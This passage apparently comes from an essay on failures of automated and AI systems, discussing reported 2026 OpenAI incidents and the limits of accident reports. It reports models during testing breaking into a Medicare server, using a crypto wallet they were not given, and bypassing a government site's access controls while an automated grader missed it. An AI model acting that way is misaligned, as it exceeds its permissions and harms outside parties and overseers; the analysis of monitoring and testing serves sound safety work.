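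OpenAI's later changes suggest what was missing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and has extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all traffic from those stages. So the models previously had live access, and some of their traffic had presumably gone unmonitored. Unmonitored traffic gets the lowest of the four levels of oversight, and an audit weeks later can find a break-in but can't prevent it. Blocking live access is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing misbehaviour.

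Severity is also hard to rate. The direct financial damage was probably small. But The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the government set up its own task force, began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms and wanted criminal charges if possible, though it had not yet determined who was legally responsible. A rating based on the cost of repairing the server would have missed nearly all of this.

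The breach was one of 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this about three months later. In a third, a model got round the access controls of an unnamed government site and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical, but the automated grader that scored its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

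OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If there were only 19 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be about one in 100 million, and by the rule of three it would take about 300 million runs without an incident to show that a new model was no worse. The true rate for agents with internet access must be higher, because many runs would have had no way to reach an outside website, and the review may have missed some incidents. Even so, tests before launch could easily miss such a failure, so here too the agent's access has to be limited according to how severe a failure would be.

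Both test cases suggest that "before launch" ends when the system can first affect someone outside the project, which is earlier than builders tend to think. If the refund shop runs its 10,000 test requests with working payment software and a live email account, a failed test is already a disclosure, so the shop should use dummy versions of both.

### The limits of case reports

The detail in cases like these makes them persuasive, but it is easy to conclude too much from them because they leave out the failures that builders prevented by listing them in advance. Suppose 100 failures are possible in some group of systems, and the builders list 80 of them and prevent 72 of those. The other 8 listed failures will happen, along with the 20 that nobody listed. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find that the builders had foreseen 8 of 28 failures, or 29%, when they had foreseen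 80% of the possible failures.

Investigators also choose cases because harm occurred, so, as with Knight Capital's loss, the reports can't show how often such failures happen. Waymo, unusually, published a count of successes, but a failure rate can't be calculated from its 7,000 crossings and 1,500 stalled cars, because one car may have crossed several dark signals before it stalled. The reports don't include a fair comparison with people either. San Francisco's streets would have jammed that evening even if there had been no robotaxis, and human drivers kill pedestrians too. Deciding whether automation was worthwhile would require knowing how often people fail at the same task.

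Hindsight especially distorts answers to the first question. Fischhoff (1975) had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that one outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people he hadn't told, even when they tried to ignore this information. Similarly, anyone who knows about the blackout will find it hard to imagine not having foreseen it.

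The remedy is to look for something written before the event. The 2015 email qualifies, because in it an engineer asked the right question three years before the first crash. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because investigators searched for such an email after they knew which sensor had failed, and employees of an airliner manufacturer write many emails about things that never go wrong. Without seeing those other emails, we can't tell whether this warning stood out.

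What the public learns about a failure also depends on who reports it. Crash investigators can demand documents, so the accounts of Boeing and Uber describe the reasoning behind the designs. Much of the story of the blackout and the Medicare breach comes from companies explaining their own failures, and they can leave out the staffing figures or the risk assessment. The accounts differ in detail partly because of these legal powers, so a less detailed account doesn't show that the builders had thought less about possible failures.

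A single case can refute a general claim. The 737 MAX shows that listing and rating a failure does not ensure that it is under control, and the blackout shows that a human check can make a system less safe. To learn how often lists work, builders would have to keep dated copies and compare them with every failure, including those that a reviewer stopped in time. Near misses are not always fully recorded. The crew that landed safely the day before the Indonesian crash left only a partial account of the fault in the aircraft's log, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.
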